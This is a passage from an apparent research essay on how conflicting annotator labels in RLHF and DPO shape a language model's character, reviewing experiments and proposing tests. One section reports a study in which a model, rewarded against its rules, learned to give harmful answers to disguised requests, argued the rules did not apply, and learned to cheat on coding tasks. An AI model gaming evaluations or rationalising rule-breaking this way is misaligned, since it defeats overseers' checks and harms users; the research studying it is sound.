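Contradictory evidence may thus favor one variable character instead of retaining several. Users who asked only one question would not notice the difference, because half of all answers would be blunt either way. They could notice it in longer conversations. If the model adopted either the blunt or the gentle character at the start of each conversation, two answers in the same conversation would match in manner 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the variable character.

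The result also depends on how plausible the variable character is initially. Pretraining data may contain few people who switch between bluntness and gentleness for no reason. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) suggests that a shortage of unusual combinations of views in training data is one reason models portray people with conflicting views as more consistent than they are. But even if the variable character started out a thousand times less likely than each of the others, it would catch up after about 24 episodes of each kind.

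Conflicting evidence might also produce an incoherent character rather than a changeable one. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it answered no, then corrected itself to yes. Marks and colleagues guess that the model had learned both that the Assistant is knowledgeable and that the Assistant answers "no" to such questions, and failed to combine the two into a believable character. They compare the model to an actor given inconsistent stage directions.

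### Rival predictions

**Narrowing to the majority's character.** An exact tie between bluntness and gentleness is unlikely, and training can turn a 60% majority for bluntness into a policy that is blunt about 98% of the time. Even the blunt character in the worked example is blunt only 75% of the time, so training would have to produce a character more extreme than any of the three to reach 98%.

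In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two people comparing coffees served at different temperatures. One liked iced coffee and the other hot, and the data didn't record who made each choice. A model trained on the pooled choices learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither person enjoyed.

The same thing could happen to a chatbot's manner. Suppose five answers range from rude to gushing, with blunt, neutral and gentle in between. Half the annotators like the blunt answer best, half like the gentle one best, and everyone prefers answers closer to their favourite. The table shows how many of its four comparisons each answer wins, counting a tie as half a win.

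| Answer | Wins among people who like bluntness | Wins among people who like gentleness | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rude | 2.5 | 0 | 31% |
| Blunt | 4 | 1 | 62.5% |
| Neutral | 2.5 | 2.5 | 62.5% |
| Gentle | 1 | 4 | 62.5% |
| Gushing | 0 | 2.5 | 31% |

No annotator likes the neutral answer best, but it gets the same score as the two favourites. Equal rewards preserve the reference model's proportions, so a model that mostly gave neutral answers before training would still mostly give them afterwards.

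Dumoulin and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model. When they pooled labels from one simulated annotator who liked short sentences and another who liked long ones, the trained model wrote many medium-length sentences. When the labels came from a single annotator who liked short and long sentences but not medium ones, the model wrote both short and long sentences. Two annotators with opposite tastes each prefer medium-length sentences to the other's favourite, whereas an annotator who likes both extremes ranks them last. Disagreement between people may therefore produce a compromise rather than variety.

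**Characters keyed to cues.** Suppose all the blunt episodes in the worked example are about computer code and all the gentle ones are about grief, and add a character who is blunt 75% of the time about code and gentle 75% of the time about grief. After twenty episodes of each kind, this character leads the variable one by $(0.75/0.5)^{40}$, or about 11 million to 1. If blunt and gentle episodes were spread evenly over both topics, the topic-dependent character would do no better than the blunt one. So contradictions favour a variable character only when nothing in the prompt predicts which manner the label will reward.

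Some cues, such as the topic, are sensible guides to manner, but others are accidental. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that labels can vary with surface wording, which the model should not learn from. A model might, for example, become gentler whenever a prompt contains the word "please".

### The averaging objection

The main objection to the hypothesis is that standard RLHF trains the policy only on the reward model's single score for each answer, not on the contradictory labels themselves. If twenty labels favor bluntness and twenty favor gentleness, the policy gets equal scores for blunt and gentle answers, not forty separate pieces of evidence about the Assistant.

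*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula for the best policy as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the starting belief and the reward as evidence. Tied rewards then provide no evidence for one character over another, so they leave the reference model's mix unchanged. In the worked example, the model would stay in the first row of the table, with all three characters equally likely, instead of moving to the last row. The trained model would have a wider range than one trained on consistent labels, but the same range as before training.

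One reply is that averages can differ by topic, as in the earlier example of gifts and travel. The reward model can score blunt answers higher on code and gentle answers higher on grief. This supports the prediction that characters depend on cues, but it doesn't explain why several characters would remain possible on a single prompt.

Another reply is that DPO trains the policy directly on the raw pairs, so the policy does encounter both kinds of label. It predicts that A will beat B with probability

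$$p = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

Each label for A pushes the policy towards A with a force proportional to $1-p$, and each label for B pushes it back with a force proportional to $p$. If 60% of labels favour A, these forces balance when $0.6(1-p) = 0.4p$, so $p = 0.6$. DPO therefore still averages the labels, but within the policy.

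This reply is stronger for real datasets, where the same pair seldom appears twice. Opposite labels on different prompts don't have to cancel, because the policy can fit each label by learning something particular about its prompt. The model's manner would then again depend on cues in the prompt, some of them meaningless.

The objection also doesn't apply to instruction tuning, in which the model imitates written answers. If some writers are blunt and others gentle, the training data contains both kinds of answer as separate examples, as the Bayesian calculation assumes. Disagreement among writers might therefore affect a model's character more directly than disagreement among people who compare answers.

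### How to tell the predictions apart

The predictions differ in when a model's manner should change.

| Prediction | Same prompt in new conversations | Later answers in one conversation | Different topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several characters survive | Manner varies | Manner tends to persist | Similar mix on each topic |
| One changeable character | Manner varies | Manner varies from answer to answer | Similar mix on each topic |
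| The majority's character | Little variation | Little variation | Follows the majority on each topic |
| Bland compromise | Little variation | Little variation | Neutral throughout |
| Characters keyed to cues | Little variation | Changes when the cue changes | Differs predictably |

The majority and cue predictions overlap when different majorities prevail on different topics, but they differ when the cue is accidental. For example, if rewording a prompt without changing its meaning makes the model gentler, the majority's considered preferences probably don't explain the change.

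Existing studies offer ways to measure these patterns. *Stable Personas* (2026) repeats conversations under identical conditions and calculates how much of the variation in trait scores comes from the assigned persona, the model, the prompt wording and leftover differences between runs. In a test of contradictory labels, the leftover share would show how much a model varies on a repeated prompt, and a share for topic would show how much it depends on cues. *PTCBENCH* (2026) gives models a personality test with and without a description of where they are and what has just happened to them. This could detect changes across situations, but how a model describes itself in a questionnaire may not match how it answers ordinary requests.

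To test whether a change in character depends on cues in the prompt, researchers could adapt the method from *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), which trains a persona on questions from one domain and measures how often it appears in others. If labels conflicted only on questions about code, a general change in character would also appear in conversations about grief, but one tied to code would not.

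The hypothesis makes no clear prediction about the characters a model can play on request. PSM traces that ability to pretraining, so a model could settle on one default character and still play a harsh critic or a kind teacher when asked. Researchers would have to test this separately by asking the model to play the same characters before and after RLHF.

Any such test would need to compare the model trained on contradictory labels with both the reference model and a model trained on consistent labels for the same prompts and answers. If contradictory labels only create a tie, a model trained on them should be about as varied as the reference model. If it is clearly more varied, that would be evidence that the labels widened the range and didn't just fail to narrow it.

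## What experiments show about the range of characters

No published experiment appears to have varied the level of annotator disagreement and then measured the characters the trained model expresses, or the variety of its answers in general. The evidence is therefore indirect. Some studies find a wide range of characters that has other causes. Others find that alignment training narrows a model's answers, but they don't test what annotator disagreement contributes.

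### The closest experiment

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied how training handles disagreement. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each of 1,761 answers, and their ratings differed 85% of the time. The team then built five training sets from the toxicity ratings: one with every rating, one with the majority's, one with only unanimous ratings, one with the first person's and one with the average. They trained seven models on these sets with DPO.

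Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Some of this gain may come from extra data, because three ratings per answer provide more training examples than one majority verdict. The result also concerns average toxicity, not the range of characters. The team sampled answers at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose the most probable next token. At that setting, a model that would otherwise be blunt in 60% of conversations and gentle in 40% could look blunt in all of them.

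The same researchers also trained separate models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on ratings from liberal, White and female participants scored 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points better on toxicity or emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservative, Black and male participants, respectively. The choice of annotators can therefore shift a model's usual manner. The experiment doesn't show whether a model trained on two groups' ratings would express both manners or only one.

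### Conflicting rules and differences between models

Contradictory instructions can also come from a model specification, the document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests on which a specification's rules conflict. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user demands a thrilling story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson.

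Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 of these requests. Another model scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). Divergence was the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever value gave the larger figure. At least two models diverged significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on over 70,000. The value that tended to come first was ethical responsibility for Claude models, emotional depth for Gemini, and efficiency for OpenAI's models and Grok.

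The team then used three language models to judge whether five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published specification. An answer counts as a failure in the table if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Requests | At least one model failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Requests that divided all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Requests that divided OpenAI's models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

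All five OpenAI models failed on 0.7% of the requests that divided them least and 9.7% of those that divided them most. Zhang and colleagues treat unanimous failure as a sign of faulty rules, because five very different answers should include an acceptable one if the rules allow any.

The table gives only modest support for that reading. When at least one model failed, all five failed 4.6% of the time in the random sample and 6.2% on requests that divided OpenAI's models. Most of the increase in unanimous failures therefore comes from failures in general being more common on these requests. The individual cases are more convincing, because for some risky but possibly legitimate questions, answering breaks a safety rule and refusing breaks the rule to assume good intentions.

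This study measures variation between models, and the conflict is in written rules rather than annotators' labels. The models also differ in size, age and training data. Each model answered each request only once, so some of the apparent differences between models could also appear between repeated answers from a single model.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measure differences between one model's own answers separately from differences between models. They collected at least 30 answers per model to each of 279 open-ended prompts and compared them on 25 measures of content, wording and format. Across the 2024, 2025 and 2026 versions of five open model families, differences between one model's own answers changed significantly on 22 measures and shrank on 17 of them. Differences between models changed significantly on 21 measures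 and grew on 14. They grew most in how the models end their answers, by 169%, and grew by 85% in how they begin them.

So models can become less like one another while each becomes more repetitive. The variety in the stress test could come from twelve models that each have one settled character. But openings and closings are only a small part of character, and Qiu and colleagues couldn't hold model size or architecture constant across the years.

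### One model with several characters

A model's answers to the same prompt can also contradict one another, as Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) show in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*. They asked each model 175 questions 20 times. A judge model sorted the answers into positions that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in position $k$, the spread is the entropy

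$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

and $e^H$ is the effective number of positions. An even split between two positions gives 2, while a 19–1 split gives 1.22.

Sixteen ordinary models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 1.06 positions. Researchers compared them with versions of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on one narrow kind of example. The version trained on insecure code had an average entropy of 0.89, equivalent to about 2.4 positions. When asked 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible descriptions of itself, whereas the original GPT-4.1 took the same position every time.

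This is the best evidence here for a wide range of characters on a repeated prompt, but the extra training examples didn't contradict one another. They all showed the same bad habit, which contradicted the model's earlier training. Graham and colleagues suggest that the old tendencies towards safe behaviour remained active beside the new ones. A clash between stages of training may therefore leave several characters available even when each stage is consistent. General damage could explain some of the model's contradictory answers, since its score on a test of school mathematics fell from 94% to 78%, but several other narrowly trained models kept their scores and still contradicted themselves.

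Adding ordinary data can also make a model more consistent. When the team mixed innocuous examples into training on politically slanted economics answers, the model became as coherent as the original again, though they ran only a few such trials. The model may have learned to slant only its economics answers, as the prediction about characters that depend on cues implies.

The low scores of ordinary models aren't strong evidence against the hypothesis. Graham and colleagues excluded matters of taste and chose questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether someone who has had four beers should drive home. Annotators would mostly agree on these questions. They disagree more about length, tone and format, but the judge would treat a curt answer and a warm one as compatible if both gave the same advice.

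### Rewards that oppose a character

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave a model a character and then rewarded it for acting against that character. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer six particular cheeses. The last two rules were easy to track because the original model had neither preference.

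In one experiment, the opposing rewards favoured harmful answers only when the request was rewritten as a mathematics problem. The table shows how often the models then gave seriously harmful answers to new requests in that form.

| Model | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No character training | 82% | About the same as with character training |
| Character training | 60% | About the same as without it |
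| Character training, with the rules still rewarded on some other prompts | Lower than 60% | 65% |

Character training slowed the change but didn't prevent it. The condition in the last row comes closest to contradictory feedback. Training rewarded following the rules on some prompts and breaking them on others, and the model learned to do both.

Parts of the character survived elsewhere. The cheese preference mostly remained, and lying on a separate test barely rose, although it rose in the model without character training. In another experiment, character-trained models rewarded for cheating on coding tasks learned to cheat on them, but they cheated about half as often as the original model on written tasks unlike the ones in training.

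These results measure how behaviour varies across situations, and they fit the idea that a model can tie its behaviour to cues. But the first experiment trained the model to respond to the cue, by rewarding harmful answers to the mathematics versions and penalising them otherwise. The model may also have kept one character and justified its harmful answers as exceptions. In 92% of the harmful answers from character-trained models, the reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the model without character training. Khursheed and colleagues measured how often particular behaviours occurred, not how many characters the model could express, and they tested only one model of moderate size.

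### Less variety after alignment

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, one in each pair with preference training and the other without it. In most comparisons, the models with preference training were less varied. We might expect the opposite if disagreement among annotators usually widened a model's range.

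In one test, the models simulated 150 people, each of whom named the colour they associated with each of 199 words, twice. The researchers measured how far apart one person's two colours were and how far apart different people's colours were, then divided the difference between these distances by $\sqrt{2}$. If one person's choices are 10 units apart on average and different people's are 30 apart, the score is 14.1. A high score means that individuals have their own stable associations. Real people scored 15.82, and every model scored much lower.

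Preference training lowered the colour score by about 0.5 on average. A second test was about which animals or politicians are most alike. In that test, preference training caused a drop of about 0.08 in the estimated probability that the simulated people held more than one concept of the same thing. For real people, that probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. The Gemma models were an exception in some conditions. Both tests measure variety in concepts, not character, across repeated or slightly altered prompts.

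The study also provides little evidence about human labels. In four of the five pairs, the preferences came from AI feedback. The fifth compared Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat, which was trained on human preferences, but Murthy and colleagues excluded Llama 2 from both tests because it gave so many invalid answers. That left no comparison of a model before and after training on human preferences. A single AI judge probably gives more consistent labels than a crowd of annotators, so the narrowing in these pairs could have been weaker or stronger with human labels.

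### Characters on request

Preference training seems to have different effects on the range of characters a model can play and on the variety within each character. The early evidence comes from *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024). Liu, Diab and Fried asked models to write statements that a particular person would agree with, such as a political liberal who supports more military spending. The table compares models built on Llama 2. Diversity is the average distance in meaning between statements that matched the assigned view.

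| Training | Statements matching the assigned view | Diversity, 7B model | Diversity, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 81.1% | 0.522 | 0.535 |
| DPO | 87.8% | 0.431 | 0.478 |
| RLHF | 90.3% | 0.353 | 0.415 |

The models with preference training expressed the assigned view better, but their statements were more alike. Liu and colleagues report that diversity fell by up to 58.2%. The largest drop in the table is 32%, so the higher figure probably involves GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data OpenAI has not published. The RLHF models were also trained on different data from the others. The comparison between imitation and DPO is better controlled, but its preferences came from AI feedback.

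All the models did worse on unusual combinations of traits, by 9.7% on average. Preference training helped somewhat. For people whose politics were unusual for their group, the smaller imitation-trained model matched the assigned view 63.8% of the time, and its DPO version 69.5%. So a model may become able to play more characters while portraying each of them more narrowly.

Newer models still have trouble with people who hold conflicting views. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted how particular Americans had answered survey questions. On political questions, all three were right exactly 13.8% of the time before the researchers added dialogue about the person, which would happen if each model gave the same default answers for everyone. The paper's own method raised accuracy to between 31% and 48%,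 but the appendix describes failures in which characters with conflicting views became consistent. It doesn't give a rate for these failures, and they come from only one method.

Other studies suggest that a model's default character often persists when it plays a role. *RoleCDE* (2026) presents nearly 24,000 dilemmas in which a role's values conflict with ordinary moral and safety norms, and finds that mainstream models systematically follow the norms even when told to stay in role. *ANIMASK* (2026) replays 40 stories with six models as the characters. The most common ending is a standstill, in which the characters keep their goals, avoid irreversible steps and wait. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a model objects to playing a neurotic, disagreeable accountant, calling the profile contradictory.

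The evidence suggests that the range of characters narrows, but none of these newer studies compares otherwise identical models with and without preference training. The default character could instead come from written rules, examples the model imitated, or safety training.

### Other causes of a wide or narrow range

Sampling temperature alone can greatly change a model's apparent range of characters. Suppose a model's first word decides whether an answer is blunt or gentle, and at temperature 1 that word is blunt 60% of the time. The answer would be blunt 69% of the time at temperature 0.5, 55% of the time at temperature 2, and always at temperature 0. Qiu et al. and Liu et al. sampled at temperature 1, whereas Ali et al. used 0, so we can't compare their results directly.

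The text before a question also affects a model's answers. Murthy and colleagues found that unrelated or scrambled text increased variety more than descriptions of people did, but variation that comes from meaningless text is weak evidence of distinct characters. A hidden system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation, could likewise narrow one product's manner or make it differ from another's.

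Training without human preference labels can also change a model's character. Khursheed and colleagues found that further reinforcement learning often weakened their model's preference for America, even when the rewards didn't oppose it. Qiu and colleagues followed two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, through successive stages of training. Many of the models' distinctive habits appeared during instruction tuning, before any preference training. The average distance in meaning between the two models' answers then fell from 0.252 to 0.172 during preference training (DPO), and to 0.164 after training with automatic checks. Comparing a pretrained model with a finished chatbot measures the combined effect of all these stages, so it can't isolate the effect of annotators.

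### A decisive experiment

A decisive test would change only the labels. Comparisons between existing datasets aren't decisive because the prompts and answers also differ. For instance, *MixDPO* (2026) uses Anthropic's data as a fairly uniform contrast to PRISM, partly because it came from only about 115 annotators. But Anthropic didn't publish which annotator gave which label, so some of the disagreement can't be seen in the data.

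Researchers could instead write pairs of answers that differ either in manner or in accuracy, and train the same model on different labels for them.

| Condition | Pairs that differ in manner | Pairs that differ in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent labels | All favour the blunt answer | All favour the accurate answer |
| Random errors | 70% favour the blunt answer | 70% favour the accurate answer |
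| Uneven tastes | 70% favour the blunt answer | All favour the accurate answer |
| Tied tastes | 50% favour the blunt answer | All favour the accurate answer |
| Tastes tied to topic | All favour blunt answers on code and gentle ones on grief | All favour the accurate answer |

The accuracy pairs separate accidents from taste, because random errors also corrupt the labels on accuracy, whereas differences in taste leave them intact.

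Existing studies provide most of the tools. *PLC-DPO* (2026) swaps the preferred and rejected answers in up to 30% of pairs, using the same random seed so that the errors are the same for every training method. Procaccia and colleagues simulated differences in taste by having a language model play three types of annotator, in proportions of 40%, 30% and 30%, who wanted different things from a description of Paris. Researchers could vary these proportions, then repeat the test with real labels from MultiPref, where four people judged each pair.

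Inconsistency within annotators needs its own experimental condition only if it follows a pattern, since random inconsistency about manner would look just like uneven tastes. If annotators' choices change with the wording of the prompt, researchers should make the labels depend on wording in the same way as on topic. They should also include this inconsistency in every annotator's labels, because Ghafouri and colleagues found it in the typical annotator, not only in a few unreliable ones.

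Each condition would need several training runs, both with DPO and with a separate reward model. Chance can break a tie, so three of five runs might produce a blunt model and two a gentle one. Pooling answers from all five models would suggest a wide range even though each model's own range was narrow. Researchers should also repeat the comparison at several values of beta, because noisy labels can have much the same effect as a larger beta.

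To measure range, the researchers would ask each model the same questions in many new conversations, at temperature 1 and with no system prompt. People would then rate how blunt the answers are without knowing which condition each came from. Twenty answers per question would be too few. For a 40% minority at a beta of 0.1, the formula predicts a manner that appears in 1.7% of answers. That manner would be absent from a sample of 20 answers 71% of the time, but from a sample of 200 only 3% of the time. Longer conversations and reworded prompts would help separate the rival predictions.

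A separate test would cover the characters a model plays on request. Part of it could use the format of *Silent Arbitration* (2026), which assigns a model two opposed personas at once, such as one who affirms and one who challenges, and sets 20 tasks, 10 suited to each. Researchers could also assign the personas one at a time and check whether the model keeps them distinct.

A reference model that is blunt in 20% of answers and gentle in 80% would be a better choice than one that is blunt in half, because an even mix cannot become more even. Averaging would then leave the model trained on tied tastes blunt in about 20% of answers, whereas a real widening would consistently move its individual runs towards an even mix.

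## How developers can handle disagreement

Each remedy for contradictory labels depends on an assumption about what caused them. If that assumption is wrong, the remedy can do harm. For example, developers might remove annotators with unusual tastes because their labels look careless.

| Remedy | What it assumes | What happens if that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering annotators, or correcting for noise as robust DPO does | Dissenting labels are mistakes | Minority preferences vanish from the reward |
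| Margins based on strength of preference | Contested answers are close in quality | Pairs that divide people sharply look like ties |
| Separate rewards for groups or individuals | People differ in lasting ways | The rewards fit people's slips and guesses |
| Tie and "no opinion" options | Some annotators have no preference | People skip comparisons that take effort |
| Clearer criteria, or a written specification | The developer's standard is the one that counts | Users who want something else go unheard |

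### Asking better questions

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no number of anonymous forced choices can reveal why annotators disagree. An even split could mean that everyone wavers, that two halves of the population firmly want opposite things, or that nobody has a preference but everyone had to pick something. The best response is to average the labels in the first case, personalise the model in the second, and ask for more information in the third.

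Repeated items separate wavering from lasting differences. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let $\tau$ be the variance between people's average choices. Then

$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person disagrees with themselves}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Both populations in this table give A 68% of the votes, so ordinary labels can't tell them apart.

| Population | Two people disagree | One person changes their choice | Difference |
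|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks A 68% of the time | 43.5% | 43.5% | 0 |
| 80% of people pick A 80% of the time, and the rest pick it 20% of the time | 43.5% | 32% | 11.5 points |

The formula assumes that people judge afresh the second time. If they repeat their first choice from memory, random slips will look like lasting preferences. A consistent misunderstanding will also look like a lasting preference, but the remedy is clearer instructions rather than personalisation. Working conditions can also change a person's judgement, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit for this.

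A "no opinion" option can distinguish someone who has no preference from someone who wavers, which repeated questions can't do. In Saravanan and colleagues' simulations, developers needed both the option and the repeated questions to choose reliably among the three responses.

One argument against offering ties is that annotators who have to choose may look harder for small differences. For this reason, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, made annotators choose unless neither answer was valid. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. However, the team had kept only the three most similar labels for each pair. If five people guess between "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better", at least three always match, so some of this consistency could be chance. Ties also require a different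 training loss because standard DPO can't use them, though *TODO* (2024) proposes a version that can.

### What filtering removes

Spam filters usually flag annotators whose labels differ from everyone else's. According to *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025), most spammers' labels resemble those of good annotators, so these filters can remove people with minority opinions instead. With most of the methods tested, removing more annotators reduced the variety of opinions without catching spammers more accurately. The filters worked best when they removed very few people.

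Filtering can also produce a high agreement score whatever the cause of the disagreement. In the HelpSteer2 data, kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 when the team kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart. Also dropping pairs with an average near zero raised it to 0.878. Suppose five people rate a pair −2, −2, 2, 2 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The filter keeps 2, 2 and 3 and records a clear preference for the second answer, although two of the five people preferred the first.

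*NUTMEG* (2025) tries to separate spam from systematic disagreement between groups of annotators. In simulations, it recovered most of the true labels for both a majority group and a minority group that had a quarter as much data as the majority. It was less accurate for the minority because some items had too few minority annotators to distinguish dissent from spam. Accuracy for the minority fell by an average of 4.22% as the spam rate rose from 0 to 25%.

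Ghafouri and colleagues report that annotators who pass attention checks still give inconsistent labels. Developers could show annotators some items more than once to find which kinds of label are inconsistent, such as ratings of greetings, and give those labels less weight without removing the annotators who gave them. Nobody has yet shown that this produces a better reward model.

### Margins

Developers can keep contested pairs but train the reward model to score the two answers closer together. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared the ordinary loss with two alternatives that account for how strong each preference is. Let $\Delta$ be the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and let $m$ be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

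| Loss | Formula | Value when $\Delta = 1$ and $m = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.31 |
| Margin | $-\log \sigma(\Delta - m)$ | 2.13 |
| Scaled | $-m \log \sigma(\Delta)$ | 0.94 |

The margin loss stays high until the gap is well above $m$. The scaled loss counts a strong preference as if it had occurred three times. On RewardBench, the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5% and the scaled loss scored 92.7%. When training started from a model that already predicted helpfulness, the ordinary loss scored 92.7%, the margin loss 93.0% and the scaled loss 93.7%.

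These gains are weak evidence about disagreement because, after the filtering, the remaining labels for each pair all favoured the same answer, so $m$ measured only how strongly people agreed. A developer could scale margins to expected disagreement by setting $m = k\,|2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the predicted share of annotators who prefer one answer. With $k = 3$, the margin would be 2.7 for a 95–5 split, 0.6 for a 60–40 split and zero for an even split.

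That would suit pairs of similar quality, but it would work badly for the college grant example, where people disagree and care about the answer to very different degrees. Scaling each person's label separately would help a little. If the 20% who might qualify called the mention much better and the other 80% called it slightly worse, their weighted votes would be 0.6 and 0.8. The mention would still lose, but by 0.29 points instead of 1.39.

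A scale learned from data is also an unreliable guide to the cause of disagreement. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that variation in answer length can affect its fitted scale, and does not assume that the scale measures annotation noise.

### Can comparisons reveal groups?

If annotators really want different things, a developer can learn a separate reward for each group. But the developer first has to find the groups, and Raheja and Pochhi report that paired comparisons alone cannot identify them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a similar finding for DPO and suggests collecting richer feedback.

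If half of a population ranks three answers ABC and the other half ranks them CBA, every pair splits 50–50. A population spread evenly over all six possible orders also splits 50–50 on every pair, although it is not divided into two opposed camps. Asking each person to rank all three answers would distinguish the two populations.

Recording who gave each label also makes a dataset much more useful, because developers can then link comparisons made by the same person. In the divided population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C, but in the evenly spread one, only a third of those who prefer A to B do. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of methods, anonymous data can't show how much preferences vary, but pairs of labels from the same person can.

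### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses those records to infer groups without demographic information. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each.

1. For each annotator, calculate how probable all their labels are under each reward model, and assign them to the model that fits best.
2. Retrain each reward model on the labels of the annotators assigned to it.
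3. Repeat until the assignments settle.

Suppose one model gives short answers an 80% chance of winning and another gives them 30%. If Ana picks the short answer four times out of five, her labels have a probability of $0.8^4 \times 0.2 = 0.082$ under the first model and $0.3^4 \times 0.7 = 0.0057$ under the second, so she joins the first group.

The policy then trains on

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

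where $r_u$ is the reward for group $u$. At each step, training finds the group with the lowest average reward and improves the policy for that group. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges a society by how its worst-off members fare. Chakraborty and colleagues adopt it because a single reward serves a group worse the smaller the group is and the more its preferences stand out.

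| Answer | Reward for group 1 (80% of people) | Reward for group 2 (20%) | Average reward | Lower reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Long | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |

Maximising the average favours short answers, while MaxMin favours medium ones. If medium answers were worth only 0.4 to each group, a policy that gave short and long answers equally often would do better under MaxMin, because each group would get 0.5. Leaving aside the KL penalty, MaxMin can therefore lead to either a policy of compromise answers or one that varies its answers.

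A weakness of MaxMin is that it compares rewards across groups, while in the Bradley-Terry formula only gaps between scores have meaning. Adding 1 to all of group 2's rewards wouldn't change any of its predicted choices, but the lower of the two groups' rewards for short, medium and long answers would become 1, 0.6 and 0. MaxMin would then choose short answers. Developers therefore have to put the groups' rewards on a common scale, and the labels don't determine how. MaxMin also gives a tiny group as much weight as a huge one, so if the tiny group's labels are mostly guesses, training may optimize for preferences that nobody holds.

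In the main experiments, GPT-4 simulated the annotators, and the method sorted all of them correctly by the fourth round. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's 42.0%, worse than guessing. The table shows how often the trained policies beat the original model, Tulu 2 7B, by each group's standards.

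| Pair of groups | Single reward, 10 to 1 | Single reward, equal groups | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 55.1% and 45.1% | 56.0% and 52.0% | 57.5% and 60.0% |
| Second pair | 54.0% and 46.0% | 53.7% and 54.0% | 54.5% and 56.0% |
| Third pair | 56.0% and 45.0% | 55.9% and 52.6% | 57.8% and 55.6% |

The paper describes equal groups for the clustering, so the middle column is probably the fairest comparison. The advantage in that column is mostly small, and the test used only 50 prompts. Real annotators also divide less clearly into two groups than simulated ones. *MPO* (2025) adds that MaxMin-RLHF takes a lot of compute, because it needs several reward models, and that balancing competing objectives makes training unstable.

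Developers can also train a model to reproduce a population's spread of answers without dividing people into groups, a goal related to Soft Preference Learning's. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on American opinion surveys. On new questions, the average distance between its answers and the public's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model. The side effects were hard to predict. For example, a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost its creative ability. The method also reproduces people's guesses as faithfully as their opinions.

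### What changes when real people's ratings differ

Ali and colleagues tested several of these choices in their study of answers to prompts about gender. An uncensored model wrote the answers, and it was sometimes told to respond as a particular kind of person, such as an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. American and German participants rated the answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Each of the 1,095 participants rated five answers on all five qualities, which produced 27,375 ratings. About a quarter of the original recruits failed the quality checks.

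Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher rating for toxicity, and 21% lower odds for stereotypical bias. Conservatives had about 27% higher odds than liberals of rating an answer more emotionally aware, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. People aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds than the youngest group of rating an answer more helpful. Country made no significant difference. Even within the groups, agreement about toxicity was low, with alphas of 0.33 to 0.44.

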